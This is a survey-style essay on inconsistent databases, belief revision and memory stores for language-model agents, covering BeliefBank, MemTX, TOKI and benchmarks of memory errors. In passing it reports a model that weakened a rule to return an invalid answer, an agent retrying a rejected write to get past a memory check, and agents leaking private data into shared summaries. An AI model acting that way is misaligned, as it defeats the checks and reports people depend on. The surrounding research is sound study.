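We assume that both rows for Ann describe the same woman, so the table breaks the rule. Deleting either row would fix it. A repair of a database r is a database r′ that satisfies the constraints and differs from r as little as possible. The difference, r Δ r′, is the set of rows that are in one database but not the other. It is minimal if no consistent database differs from r in only some of those rows. This table has two repairs, one with Ann in Paris and one with Ann in Lyon. Deleting both rows would also satisfy the rule, but it isn't a repair because deleting one is enough.

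A consistent answer to a query q is an answer that q returns in every repair:

cqa(q, r) = ⋂ { q(r′) : r′ is a repair of r }.

| Question | Ann in Paris | Ann in Lyon | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Bob live? | Nice | Nice | Nice |
| Where does Ann live? | Paris | Lyon | None |
| Does Ann have a city? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does Ann live in Paris or Lyon? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many people are there? | 2 | 2 | 2 |

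An earlier proposal by Bry ignored every row involved in a violation. Chomicki, in *Consistent Query Answering*, objects that this discards useful information. In the example, only Bob would remain, and the table would no longer imply that Ann has a city. Chomicki recommends giving totals as a range. If one county has two conflicting counts of a candidate's votes, 541 and 560, and another county has one count, 302, the total is between 843 and 862.

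Consistent answers can still be false. If Ann lives in Lille, both of her rows are wrong, but every repair puts her in Paris or Lyon. Bob's city is certain only in the sense that no row conflicts with it. If a clerk adds a row that says Bob lives in Lille, "Nice" is no longer a consistent answer, so new data can remove answers as well as add them.

### Which change is smallest?

A repair can sometimes add facts. If a table lists Ana as married to Tomas but doesn't list Tomas as married to Ana, one repair deletes the entry and another adds the missing one. Wijsen notes in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* that a designer who thinks most violations come from missing facts can rank repairs by how little they delete. Only the repair that adds the missing entry would then count.

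Repairs can also differ in size. Suppose a table lists three marriages, Ana–Tomas, Eva–Tomas and Eva–Karl, and nobody may have two spouses. One repair deletes Eva–Tomas, and the other deletes Ana–Tomas and Eva–Karl. Both are minimal in the sense defined above, since neither set of deletions contains the other. Choosing the repair with the fewest deletions would remove Eva–Tomas. But if Eva–Tomas comes from a marriage register and the other two come from gossip, it makes more sense to keep Eva–Tomas. Wijsen describes *prioritised repairs*, which use such preferences between conflicting facts.

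### The cost of consistent answers

If 40 people each have two cities, the database has 2⁴⁰ repairs, or about 1.1 trillion. A program can often avoid building them by rewriting the query. To find everyone whose city is certain, it asks for each person x and city y such that

Lives(x, y) ∧ for every z, if Lives(x, z) then z = y.

An ordinary database can answer this with one query on the inconsistent table. Other queries are much harder, even when they look similar. *Database Repairs* (Özçep, 2020) compares three logical forms, shown here with invented subjects. In each, the question is whether the answer is "yes" in every repair.

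| Question | Each… has one… | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does anybody live in a city whose country is on record? | person, city; city, country | One rewritten query |
| Have a teacher and a pupil named each other as favourites? | teacher, favourite pupil; pupil, favourite teacher | Fast, but no such rewriting exists |
| Do any person and any firm share a city? | person, city; firm, city | coNP-complete |

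For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check but can be hard to find. In the last row, the counterexample would be a repair in which no person and firm share a city. To find one, a program has to reserve each city for either people or firms so that every person and every firm has at least one of their listed cities available. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, which no method solves quickly in every case unless P = NP.

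Koutris and Wijsen proved that these are the only levels of difficulty for yes-or-no queries that combine conditions with "and", use no table twice and concern tables with primary keys. With other constraints, the problem ranges from easy to undecidable (no program can solve it in every case).

These results measure how the work grows with the database when the query is fixed. *Getting to the Root* (Hannula, 2026) lets the query grow too. Under standard assumptions, the problem then becomes harder than coNP-complete problems, even if every query allows rewriting and every key is a single column.

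Hannula also identifies cases that stay manageable. An example is a chain of tables that links each person to a firm, each firm to a city and each city to a country. The question is whether anybody has a complete chain. With k tables and n rows, evaluating the rewritten query naively can take about nᵏ steps. A faster program works backwards, removing every firm that has at least one listed city without a country, then every person who has at least one listed firm that is no longer there. If anybody is left, the answer is "yes" in every repair. This takes time proportional to n, and it works because the keys let one starting point, the person, determine everything else in the chain. Hannula proves that the problem remains feasible for queries with single-column keys that allow rewriting, as long as the number of starting points has a fixed limit.

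Özçep reported in 2020 that industry still cleaned data mostly with ad hoc rules, and that programs for consistent query answering were only prototypes.

### Accepting changes while old violations remain

The standard theory of checking updates assumes that the database satisfied every rule before the update. Decker and Martinenghi (2011), in *Inconsistency-Tolerant Integrity Checking*, observe that this is rarely true. For example, designers add rules without checking old data, or staff turn off the checks while they load a large backup.

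Their solution is to treat each rule as a collection of cases. The rule that a person has one city has a separate case for every person and pair of cities. Let S(D) be the set of cases that hold in database D, and let Dᵁ be the database after update U. A sound inconsistency-tolerant method accepts U only if

S(D) ⊆ S(Dᵁ),

so every case that held before the update still holds after it. For the table with Ann and Bob, a method that accepts every such update gives these results:

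| Update | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add Claire in Lille | Accept | No other row is about Claire |
| Add Bob in Lyon | Reject | It conflicts with Nice |
| Add Ann in Lille | Reject | It adds conflicts with Paris and Lyon |
| Delete Ann in Lyon | Accept | It removes a conflict and adds none |

A program that rechecked the whole table would reject Claire's row because Ann would still have two cities. Decker and Martinenghi show that many existing methods already tolerate old violations without extra computation, since they check only the cases that an update could affect.

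This kind of check can keep new conflicts out of a store of a model's answers. It can also block a correction, such as Ann's move to Lille, unless the same update deletes both of her old rows.

### Belief revision

Logicians have studied similar problems as questions about rational belief. The standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a *belief set* K, which contains everything that follows logically from it. Expansion, K + p, adds a belief p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. Revision, K * p, adds p and keeps the beliefs consistent, which takes one contraction and one expansion:

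K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

There is usually more than one way to contract. The largest subsets of K that don't imply p are called *remainders*, and they resemble repairs. A person could keep one remainder, or only the beliefs that all the remainders share. AGM also allows a middle option, in which a selection function picks the best remainders and the person keeps the beliefs those share. Similarly, a database can use one repair, all of them, or only the preferred ones.

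Chomicki describes repair as revising a database by its own constraints. The constraints correspond to the new belief p in AGM revision, so a repair always satisfies them, just as AGM revision always accepts p. If a constraint is wrong, the repair has to remove the true facts that conflict with it.

The idea of minimal change works better for databases than for belief sets. Özçep cites a result that Hans Rott published in 2000. Suppose a consistent belief set X contains ¬α, and Y₁ and Y₂ are two different candidates for its revision by α. Some belief β is in one candidate but not the other, say in Y₁ but not in Y₂. Now compare two sentences:

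- "¬α or β" is in X and Y₁ but not in Y₂, so Y₂ makes a change that Y₁ doesn't.
- "α and β" is in Y₁ but not in X or Y₂, so Y₁ makes a change that Y₂ doesn't.

No candidate repair includes all of another's changes, so every candidate counts as minimal. The argument depends on belief sets containing sentences such as "¬α or β", which people would believe only because they follow from something else. A database doesn't store such consequences. It resembles what logicians call a *belief base*, a set of beliefs that a person holds independently, from which the rest follow.

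Belief bases also make it easier to find the source of a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, and we can't tell from the set which ones caused the conflict. An inconsistent base that lists two cities for Ann and one for Bob still shows that the conflict is about Ann.

Belief bases also avoid AGM's most disputed principle, recovery, which requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the removal. In the encyclopedia's example, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Recovery would restore the belief that she had a son and a daughter, even though the only evidence for it was the novel.

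Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their value for inquiry and giving up the lowest-ranked first. A law of nature would normally outrank a single observation. The theory sets conditions that a ranking must meet but doesn't supply the ranking.

### BeliefBank

BeliefBank, the 2021 system by Kassner and colleagues, used confidences and rule weights to decide which of a language model's answers to reject. The model, Macaw, answered yes-or-no questions about animals and plants and gave a confidence for each answer. BeliefBank stored each answer as a triple, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). Each rule also had a weight, such as 0.8 for the rule that dogs have tails.

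A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then chose a truth value for every statement. It treated the model's answers as further constraints, so it minimised

(total weight of the answers it changes) + (total weight of the rules it breaks).

Take an invented case in which the model believes that a pine is a tree (0.9), a plant (0.9) and a vertebrate (0.6). Two rules, each with a weight of 1, say that trees are plants and that no plant is a vertebrate. There are eight possible combinations of truth values:

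| Beliefs to drop | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| **Vertebrate** | **0.6** | **0** | **0.6** |
| Tree | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Plant | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Tree and vertebrate | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tree and plant | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Plant and vertebrate | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| All three | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The solver drops "vertebrate" because doing so gives the smallest penalty. The belief that a pine is a tree supports the belief that it is a plant. If the first belief were missing and the confidence for "vertebrate" were 0.95, the solver would drop "plant" instead. Kassner and colleagues report a similar real case, in which Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate, and the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate".

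BeliefBank's other mechanism, feedback, added stored beliefs to the prompt before new questions. Macaw no longer answered that swallows have gills once the prompt included its own earlier answer that they are not fish. One version of feedback picked three random beliefs about the same animal or plant, and another picked the three that would conflict most strongly with a possible answer.

The experiment used 2,612 constraints and 12,525 true-or-false facts about 85 kinds of animals and plants. The questions arrived in ten batches, and the solver ran after each batch. The table gives the results after the last batch. F1 measures accuracy on the true statements, and consistency is 1 minus the conditional violation rate.

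| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random feedback about the same subject | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver accounts for most of the improvement. Random feedback raised accuracy by more than eight points without improving consistency.

Macaw's errors suited the method because most were false statements it had accepted, and rules that forbid combinations are good at removing these. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. The test also favoured the solver, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and then derived the other labels from the same rules that the solver enforced. Following the rules therefore tended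 to bring the answers closer to the labels, whether or not the rules were right about a particular animal.

Macaw's weights never changed, so outside BeliefBank it would still have called a pine a vertebrate. (Some researchers try to repair the weights themselves.)

### How a rat became a cat

Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this answer. Macaw also believed that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked such features to cats. An example with invented numbers shows how this can cause the reversal. Suppose Macaw's denial has a weight of 0.9 and a strong rule against rats being cats has a weight of 1. Accepting that a rat is a cat then carries a penalty of 1.9. If seven weak rules, each with a weight of 0.3, favour "cat", rejecting it carries a penalty of 2.1, so the solver accepts it.

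The new set of beliefs violates rules with a lower total weight, but it replaces a true belief with a false one. Adding up the weights treats each weak rule as independent evidence. However, catching mice and having a tail are poor evidence that something is a cat, and many of the features cats share with rats occur together.

Feedback can spread such errors. After Macaw wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, including that answer in the prompt led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog. Correct beliefs can help in the same way. When a person corrected the false beliefs left after the first batch, about six on average, final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points, not counting the corrections themselves.

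### Successors and newer models

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced ConCoRD, which replaced the handwritten rules with an entailment model that predicts which answers are compatible. ConCoRD needs no further training of the language model, but it adds computation to each answer, and the best entailment model varies by subject. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes REFLEX, which connects statements and rules in a graph and gives each rule its own confidence. BeliefBank instead had one tuned weight for its main rules and another for the weaker reverse rules, such as the rule that something with a tail is a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail.

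In recent work, a language model often translates a problem into logic and another program solves it. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) studies what happens when the solver finds that the constraints can't all hold. In one example, the task was to colour the points of a network so that no two neighbours matched, which was impossible. When the model was told only that there was no solution, it weakened the rule about neighbours and returned a colouring in which some neighbours matched. In another run, the solver also returned a *minimal unsatisfiable core*, a set of conflicting constraints that would no longer conflict if any one were removed. The model then checked the rule, kept it and correctly reported that the task was impossible.

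The experiments covered only 77 problems and two open models, so they don't show how the strongest current models would behave. Still, they suggest that a belief store should give a model the conflicting claims and rules together. A model told only that there is an inconsistency may delete a true claim to remove it.

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) uses *hard* constraints, which every solution must satisfy, and *soft* constraints, which have weights. Its worked example can be read as a plan that must include A or B, where B requires C. The user would rather avoid A (weight 1) and C (weight 3). The best plan includes only A, with a penalty of 1, because choosing B would also require C, with a penalty of 3.

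A hard constraint that no rat is a cat could have prevented BeliefBank's mistake about the rat, because no number of weak rules could outweigh it. But a hard constraint also rules out any real exceptions, however strong the evidence for them. Hard constraints are best reserved for rules that have no exceptions, such as the rule that nobody has two birth years.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) adjusts degrees of support instead of choosing truth values. Its system records which claims depend on which, and recalculates the strength of the conclusion when a debate between models weakens a basic assumption. This keeps the degrees of support consistent with each other, but the result still depends on whether the recorded dependencies are correct.

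### Who supplies the rules and the weights?

For BeliefBank, people selected implications from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense facts, and checked them by hand. The rules about incompatible categories were based on the approximation that neighbouring categories in a hierarchy never overlap. Kassner and colleagues tried different rule weights on 1,072 labelled facts about seven animals and plants and kept the weights that gave the highest accuracy. This work is feasible for simple facts about nature, but a store covering law, medicine and current affairs would need far more rules and labels.

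Kassner and colleagues suggested getting the rules from the language model too, for instance whether something can be both an animal and a plant. This saves labour, but a model that holds a false belief may also produce a false rule that supports it. The solver would then find no conflict, or would remove a true belief that conflicted with both.

Small changes to the weights can also change the outcome. If the rule that no plant is a vertebrate had a weight of 0.5 in the pine example, the repair with the lowest penalty would break that rule, for a penalty of 0.5, and keep all three beliefs. The model's confidences are no more reliable, since removing a confident mistake carries a high penalty. A solver can guarantee the lowest total penalty even when the penalties themselves are poorly chosen.

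Conflicts among three or more claims need further weights. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) outlines a scheme in which a model rates how well claims fit together in pairs and larger groups. However, the usual ways of converting these ratings into input for MaxSAT solvers don't preserve the weights.

### When to leave a conflict open

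Somebody who has to post a parcel to Ann must pick a city. Somebody compiling a list of confirmed addresses can leave her off. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the best answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

If Paris and Lyon are equally likely, the probability p that a guess is right is at most 0.5, so guessing is worthwhile only when the loss from a wrong answer is smaller than the gain from a right one. If the loss is nine times the gain, p must exceed 0.9. Choosing one repair is therefore reasonable when mistakes are minor or there is good evidence for one side. When mistakes are serious and the weights are little better than guesses, it is safer to return only the answers that hold in every repair.

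That policy can discard too much. Suppose 100 documents place Ann in Paris and one wrongly places her in Lyon. If the store keeps a single row for each city, the policy treats Paris as no more certain than Lyon. Anyone who can add a row to the store can therefore make a well-supported answer disappear by contradicting it. Prioritised repairs solve this if the store records how reliable its sources are.

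Confidences can also be used to score answers. *Rewriting Consistent Answers on Annotated Data* (2024) attaches a value to each fact and scores an answer by its lowest value in any repair. Suppose Ann's row for Paris has a value of 0.9 and her row for Lyon has 0.4. Within each repair, the claim that she has a city takes the highest value among the rows that support it. The claim scores 0.9 in the repair that keeps the Paris row and 0.4 in the repair that keeps the Lyon row, so its consistent value is 0.4. The claim that she lives in Paris scores 0 because the second repair doesn't include the Paris row.

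*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) takes a related approach to filtering language models' reasoning. It uses a graph of which claims follow from which to remove doubtful steps without leaving later claims unsupported. The method provides a statistical guarantee about errors instead of a check against every repair. GPT-4o built the graphs and had difficulty with long answers containing many claims, though newer models may do better.

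A store can resolve the same conflict differently for different questions. It can keep both of Ann's rows, use Paris for the parcel, and leave her off the list of confirmed addresses. If it deleted the Lyon row after posting the parcel, it would treat Paris as certain in every later answer, and a returned parcel would be the first sign that Paris had been a guess.

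## Belief stores outside the model and the control of writes

BeliefBank repaired its store after each batch of questions, so a false answer could stay there and appear in later prompts until the next repair. A database tries to reject bad changes before storing them, which works only if every change has to pass the same check.

No declared rule can reject a training step that makes two of a model's beliefs conflict. A belief store outside the model is ordinary data, so its designers can build a check that rejects conflicting writes. This is difficult because several AI agents may write to the store at once, and each composes its own updates.

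### Two agents and one limit

Transactions are *atomic*, so a database can't record only half of Ana and Tomas's divorce. They are also *isolated* to some degree, which limits how much transactions running at the same time can interfere with each other.

Suppose a university allows each instructor at most five advisees, and Dr Lind has four. Two agents each want to add one:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Advisees on record |
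|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts 4 | | 4 |
| 2 | | Counts 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Adds Maya | | 4 |
| 4 | | Adds Omar | 4 |
| 5 | Commits | | 5 |
| 6 | | Commits | 6 |

The failure that left Harbour Press with no staff is called write skew. It happens when two transactions change different rows but each relies on a condition that involves both rows.

Whether a database prevents this depends on its isolation level. Under *read committed*, the default in PostgreSQL, a query reads only changes that other transactions have already committed, so neither agent sees the other's new advisee. Under *snapshot isolation*, each transaction reads the database as it was when the transaction started, so both agents count four. Only the *serializable* level, which makes transactions act as if they ran one after the other, rules out the error. The database cancels one of the two transactions, and when that agent tries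 again, it counts five.

An agent can also lock Dr Lind's row before counting, which makes other agents that request the same lock wait. But this doesn't stop an agent that adds a student without requesting the lock.

### Giving the rules to the model

Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra whether agents could do the checking themselves. They chose six rules that a university database's schema didn't declare. Two required identifiers and names to be unique across several tables of course content, and two required identifiers and emails to be unique across the tables of people, students and instructors. The other two were the limit of five advisees and a functional dependency requiring people with the same role to have the same access profile.

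For each of the six rules, they described one change to the data and had each model write the SQL for it five times, for a total of 60 trials. They then repeated the trials with all six rules in the prompt.

| What the SQL did | Rules not stated | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Made the change only if a condition held, with no error otherwise | 0 | 40 |
| Checked the rule and raised an error if the change broke it | 0 | 15 |
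| Checked nothing | 60 | 4 |
| Empty response | 0 | 1 |

The first column of results reflects less badly on the model than it seems to. A model can't know that a university allows five advisees rather than six unless it is told, and an INSERT without its own check is good SQL when the database enforces the limit. The results do show that a rule can be broken when nobody has given it to the model or written it into the database.

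The results with the rules stated are more worrying. In the 40 silent cases, a change that would break the rule affects no rows and produces no error. Unless the agent checks the number of affected rows, it may tell Omar that he has an adviser when he doesn't. Many of the checks also fail when two agents work at once, for the reason shown in the table about Dr Lind. Only one of the 60 responses used the serializable isolation level with retries. Another locked seven of the eight tables to insert a single row, which would have made almost everybody else wait.

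Kalumin and Deshpande judged the SQL by reading it and didn't run the competing transactions, so the trials don't show how often violations would occur in practice. The trials also covered only two models and one scenario per rule. Still, one careless writer is enough to break a rule, and four responses ignored rules stated in the prompt.

Their remedy is to have the database enforce the constraints, using what they call constraint indexes. For unique emails, a shared index lists every email in the three tables of people. A transaction must reserve its email in that index before it adds a row, so two agents using the same email conflict even if they write to different tables. With 256 clients working at once, the prototype ran at 81% to 99% of the speed of a database with no checks when enforcing key and uniqueness rules, and at 79% when enforcing the limit on advisees.

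The prototype relies on every writer calling its reservation functions, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending ordinary SQL straight to the tables. Codd wanted to close this loophole when he demanded proof that no other language could bypass the rules. Closing it looks like an engineering problem, since a database can refuse an agent direct access to a table, but until somebody does so, agents can skip the check.

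### A write is not yet a belief

A limit on advisees, even if perfectly enforced, does not stop an agent from recording something false and acting on it a moment later. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a protocol between agents and their shared memory. The protocol treats recording something, believing it and acting on it as separate steps.

Suppose a support agent uses a lookup tool to check order 841 and finds that the customer can have a refund. The record of this belief contains the entity (the order), an attribute and its value. It also contains the source, a weight for the source's authority, the writer's confidence, the period for which the belief holds, permissions, and links to any records it derives from. A type field distinguishes beliefs from summaries, user profiles, copies and actions.

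A record can progress through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. Three other states are for records that leave this path. MemTX quarantines a record that fails a check, marks it as superseded if a better value replaces it, and revokes it for good if somebody withdraws it. The agent's first entry about order 841 is tentative, and other agents normally can't see it. To commit it, the agent needs it to pass four checks:

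1. *Evidence.* The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9, as the user's own input does.
2. *Validity.* The period for which the belief holds must include the present.
3. *Conflict.* MemTX looks for a different value for the same attribute of the same entity. Values for different periods can coexist. If the rival value was committed after this transaction began, MemTX rejects the new value as out of date, however good its source. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This check also rejects a belief that derives from a revoked one, or that would share private information more widely.
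4. *Dependencies.* Nothing that the belief derives from, however indirectly, may be awaiting revocation.

The conflict check uses fixed rules rather than a language model's judgement, so it is predictable. It still depends on entity resolution, and would miss a conflict between "order 841" and "Ana's order" if the two were not identified as the same order.

The agent now wants to issue the refund, which it can't take back. A gate blocks any irreversible action while a tentative record outside the transaction's starting snapshot is pending, including the agent's own drafts. So the agent has to commit its belief about the order first. If the transaction is in the highest risk class, the snapshot must also contain at least one action-safe record. (That record needn't have anything to do with refunds, which weakens the protection considerably.)

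Finally, if the lookup tool was wrong and somebody revokes the belief, MemTX follows the links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and quarantines summaries and profiles so that an agent can rebuild them. It logs reversible actions for somebody to undo, but can only record the damage from irreversible ones, such as the refund. This is cruder than truth maintenance, because it would also revoke a derived belief that has a second, independent justification.

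### Testing MemTX

Li and colleagues found no existing test with several writers and later retractions, so they wrote one. It has 90 cases in six groups, covering false tool results, late writes, reading other agents' drafts, contradictions, leaks of private information and failures to clean up after a retraction. Sixty cases are traps, and the other 30 are legitimate tasks, so a system can't score well by blocking everything.

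In one trap, a credit analyst's agent drafts an assessment from a loan applicant's private bank records. Another agent then prepares a risk score for an outside lender, lists the private records as its sources and tries to share the score. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the store should refuse the score.

They compared MemTX with eight alternatives, namely their own versions of five published systems and three of those with one MemTX feature added. The best alternative was Cordon, a system for transactions around tools, with MemTX's cascade added. Here are the shares of cases that MemTX, Cordon and two other published systems completed correctly:

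| Model | MemTX | Cordon with cascade | TOKI | MemState |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 53.3% | 34.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 57.8% | 41.1% |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, MemTX and Cordon were two cases apart, which is effectively a tie. They differed more in a simulation of 24 refund decisions. With Cordon's version, GPT-5.5 took an irreversible action based on a wrong value in a quarter of the episodes, while none of the five models did so with MemTX. On 56 harder cases that combine several faults, GPT-5.5 scored 92.9% with MemTX and 76.8% with Cordon.

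The protocol's designers also wrote the tests, and each group of cases targets a failure that MemTX was built to prevent. MemState's low scores therefore partly reflect that it was built for a different purpose. Removing the conflict check, the permission rules or the cascade lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points each, but in a replay with scripted agents, removing the evidence check or the validity check did not change it.

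The runs with language models also used only the weaker form of the gate, which doesn't require an action-safe record. Li and colleagues tested the effect of forcing every transaction into the highest risk class. When existing records already counted as action-safe, results barely changed for four of the five models. When they didn't, MemTX completed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases, because agents could no longer see records they legitimately needed.

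Two failures matter more for a belief store than the scores do. In one group of harder cases, an agent reads private information and retypes it into a shared summary without listing the source. Every system failed all of these cases with every model. MemTX, including its cascade, can only follow recorded links. In another group, MemTX correctly rejects a late write, but the agent tries again in a new transaction. The new snapshot already includes the rival value, so the write no longer counts as late and can override that value if its source has more authority. The gate worked as designed both times. Such retries are hard to forbid because they are much like what we'd want from an agent after a harmless error.

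### When a fact held and when somebody recorded it

MemTX needs a notion of time to recognise a late write. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) gives every fact two periods, one for when it held in the world (valid time) and one for when the store accepted it (system time). In Wang's example, the store lists penicillin as Alice's medication from March, and another writer records amoxicillin on 15 April.

Suppose the new entry says that Alice switched on 1 April. A query for what she was taking on 10 April returns penicillin if it uses the record as it stood on 12 April, and amoxicillin if it uses the record as it stood on 16 April. A doctor who checked on 12 April and acted on "penicillin" read the record correctly, but with only one timeline nobody could establish that afterwards.

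In TOKI, two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and predicate, different objects, and valid times that overlap. Wang describes four ways in which memory systems already settle such conflicts, and works out what isolation each one needs:

| Method | What happens to Alice's record | Isolation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | Amoxicillin replaces penicillin | Read committed |
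| Weigh the evidence | The entry with the higher confidence stays | Snapshot isolation |
| Wait for confirmation | A clinician decides | Read committed, plus a record of the clinician's reply |
| Apply a policy | The hospital's rules on medicines decide | Serializable, for the table of rules |

Every method moves the losing entry to an audit row, so a later reader can find out what the store used to contain and why it changed.

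Many systems have a language model judge which of the conflicting entries should take precedence. The judge may choose differently on a rerun of the same conflict, and the store's history then can't be reproduced. TOKI saves each verdict with the inputs and settings that produced it, and a rerun reads the saved verdict instead of calling the judge again. Wang proves, within a formal model of database transactions, that some logging of this kind is necessary for repeatable results. Logging doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so if the judge wrongly chose penicillin, every rerun will repeat that choice.

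TOKI's definition of a contradiction is also too broad for many beliefs. It amounts to a functional dependency on every predicate, so it treats a patient having two medications at once as a contradiction, though many patients do. A designer would have to declare which predicates allow only one value, as a database designer does for each column.

### Is agent memory a database?

In *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, Orogat and Mansour (2026) argue that it is not, because database operations (create, read, update and delete) act on single records, whereas whether a memory is correct depends on how its whole state develops. In their example, an agent stores a project deadline of 15 March and later appends a new deadline of 20 April. Both stay in the store, and a search may return the old one. When the store fills up, it discards the deadline because of its age and keeps a note about somebody's lunch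 preferences.

They set six conditions for a correct memory. An ordinary database has something close to each:

| Condition | Rough database equivalent |
|---|---|
| A query returns the latest value as current | A table of past values, and a query for the newest |
| Every change obeys the declared policies | Constraints checked at commit |
| Changing a fact triggers a review of facts that depend on it | A trigger, if somebody has recorded the dependency |
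| The history and sources of a fact survive revision | Audit rows |
| The active memory stays within a limit | A cap on the number of rows |
| Reading a fact makes the system less likely to forget it | A query and an update in one transaction |

Orogat and Mansour would object to the last row. They hold that a database can record that somebody read a fact, but that the read remains separate from the change. But in practice, a transaction that contains both has the same effect. They describe their arguments as structural claims rather than theorems.

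Their prototype, MemState, suggests that the disagreement is smaller than the title implies. It groups facts into topics, such as a website redesign, and each field of a topic keeps its past values with their dates and sources. An *extension* link connects two topics when a change to one may force a change to the other. If the website's deadline changes, for example, MemState flags the linked milestones for review. An *association* link connects topics that are merely related and does not trigger a review. MemState handles each change as a transaction with integrity constraints, testing the proposed new state against its declared policies before it commits or cancels the whole change.

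Orogat and Mansour are right that standard databases leave programmers to build most of this. But that supports putting the rules in the database, because an agent responsible for retiring an old deadline will sometimes fail to do so, just as agents failed to check for a sixth advisee. The two papers differ mainly over which rules the system should provide ready-made.

The rule that reading a fact protects it from being forgotten is questionable, because people may ask about a false rumour every day, and each question would make it more prominent without adding evidence. Orogat and Mansour also note a privacy problem, since one customer's questions could affect which topics another customer sees. Their paper shows that the design can be built but doesn't measure whether it gives better answers.

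### Keeping the evidence apart from the belief

All these systems start from an existing entry. In conversation, a language model usually writes that entry by turning what a user typed into a short fact, and the original wording may then be lost. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) keeps both the wording and the fact. It stores the user's message as evidence that the system never edits, though users can delete it. A model then proposes beliefs based on the message, and each accepted belief keeps a link to its source.

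Before accepting a belief, Eywa compares it with the message in four respects:

- The belief must share enough wording with the message.
- Exact values such as dates, prices and web addresses must match.
- The subject must appear in the message or be somebody the system already knows.
- Negation and uncertainty must survive.

Suppose Ana writes "I might leave Harbour Press in May", and the model proposes "Ana left Harbour Press in May". The wording, date and subject pass their checks, so only the uncertainty check can catch the error. In an audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed beliefs, mostly because the source didn't support them well enough or the model had invented a value. Joshi doesn't report how many of the 121 accepted beliefs were wrong.

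Keeping the evidence makes it possible to correct mistakes. A better model can later reread Ana's message and correct the belief, which is impossible when the store contains only "Ana left Harbour Press in May". However, the link shows only that a source supports a belief. If Ana was joking or lying, the belief is false even though Eywa has recorded its source correctly.

### Wrong entries

How often do models write the wrong thing? Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested several commercial and open memory systems on long conversations with 20 simulated users. In one example, a user explains that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, and the system stores "dislikes parrots". These are the results on the shorter version of the test:

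| System | Accuracy of stored entries | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Supermemory | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

Most failed updates were omissions. Fewer than 2% were wrong changes, but Chen and colleagues caution that this low rate is not reassuring, since few updates reached the point where a wrong change was possible. Often the system had never stored the old fact, so it had nothing to update. Constraints on writes cannot prevent omissions, because they apply only when a write happens.

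The systems date from 2025 and have probably improved, but a better model may not be enough. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems and found that a stronger model inside them helped little and sometimes made things worse. In one test, a character called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. A system that shortens this to "Sylas draws elaborate maps" has lost the condition, but the stored sentence will pass any check on its form. Another test looks for false contradictions, such as when a system treats liking pizza and liking ramen as incompatible and deletes one of them.

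A wrong entry in a belief store can be worse than no entry. In the arithmetic tests of *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models with an empty memory declined to answer, but models confidently gave wrong answers when their memory had kept a wrong conclusion without the figures behind it. Some of the strongest models still declined in that case, but they gave the inherited wrong value when they had to answer through a form with no option for "insufficient information". A NOT NULL constraint on a belief store could likewise lead a model to supply a value it doesn't know.

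### Entries that the model doesn't use

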